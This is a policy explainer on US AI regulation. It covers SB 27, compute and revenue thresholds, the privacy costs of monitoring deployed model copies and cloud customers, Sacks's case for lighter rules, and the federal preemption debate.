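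The American laws already mix the two approaches, since a model's training decides whether a law applies and the company's revenue decides how much it requires. A California bill introduced in December, SB 27, would go further towards regulating companies. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would cover developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and have trained at least one model using more than 10^25 operations. For a set period after a model's weights last changed, such a company could not use that model to automate its AI research. A company that updated a model every few hours would keep restarting this period, so it might have to freeze a version before using it for that research. Lifland and colleagues support the bill because they want AI development to slow down.

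### The privacy cost

Someone has to examine a copy to find out whether it has changed, and that copy may hold a patient's diagnosis or a letter to a lawyer. Wilf-Townsend warns that continuous monitoring of individual copies could raise real privacy concerns. Learning on a user's own computer protects the user's secrets but prevents anyone else from noticing a dangerous change.

Monitoring by cloud providers has the same difficulty. Goemans and colleagues report that critics consider identity checks on cloud customers incompatible with privacy rules, and they doubt that reading customers' activity on a large scale would be lawful or affordable. They suggest combining signals, so that a provider might look at a customer's records only if software had flagged dangerous content, computing use had jumped, and the activity didn't match a verified customer's legitimate business. Most customers'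 records would then stay private, but the drug company is a verified customer with a legitimate reason to study viruses, so the provider probably wouldn't look at its records either.

Running the same automatic tests on every copy and reporting only the scores would be less intrusive. An inspector who learns that a copy refused 49 of 50 dangerous requests learns almost nothing about its owner. If another copy refused only 20, somebody would have to find out why, and that might mean reading the notes. Regulators could instead limit in advance how developers let their models change, an option Wilf-Townsend also considers. Nobody would have to read anything, but the limits would probably also block a lot of useful learning.

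### Why model rules remain

One objection to this is that the underlying model still limits what a system can do. Many of the best-known cases in which tools added ability, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, and the same tools would achieve far less with a weak model. Goemans and colleagues largely accept this, and want the other kinds of rule to complement model-level rules, which they expect to remain important for years. But they add that as widely available models improve, more people will be able to do dangerous things without the best model.

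Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if some duties moved from developers to the firms that build on their models. But Google also sells cloud computing, so not all of their proposals favour the company. Their position makes sense for current products, since most language models do not keep learning after release.

### The case for lighter rules

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks a threshold of 10^25 operations is much too low. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that the leading models are associated with about 10^27, a hundred times as many. He argues that small developers would have to follow rules meant for the most advanced models, and that rich laboratories could absorb the cost more easily. In October, Sacks said that a federal bill drafted by Anthropic would eventually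 cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

Compliance costs are a heavier burden for small companies. A cost of $2 million a year is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $20 million and 0.02% for one that earns $10 billion. Computing also gets cheaper, so a fixed computing threshold covers more companies every year. Even Goemans and colleagues, who want more kinds of regulation, acknowledge that licensing could protect established companies and that internal safety rules can turn into box-ticking.

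But Kaplan's figures weaken the comparison with 10^27. If some of the models that advanced the frontier took fewer than 10^26 operations, a threshold of 10^25 is less than a factor of ten below them. A revenue test also deals with much of the problem. Under SB 53, a start-up that trains a large model has to publish a short report and disclose serious incidents, but it doesn't have to write a risk plan or send the state regular assessments.

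Companies that sell across the country also have reason to prefer one federal law to several state laws with different deadlines. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In November 2026, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

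In October, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices applies to companies, so it doesn't depend on how much computing they used or whether a model has changed since release.

Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would create a federal framework and, for three years, override state laws specifically about developing AI models. If it passed as written, it could suspend much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January, but the bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds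 vote in both houses to override a veto.
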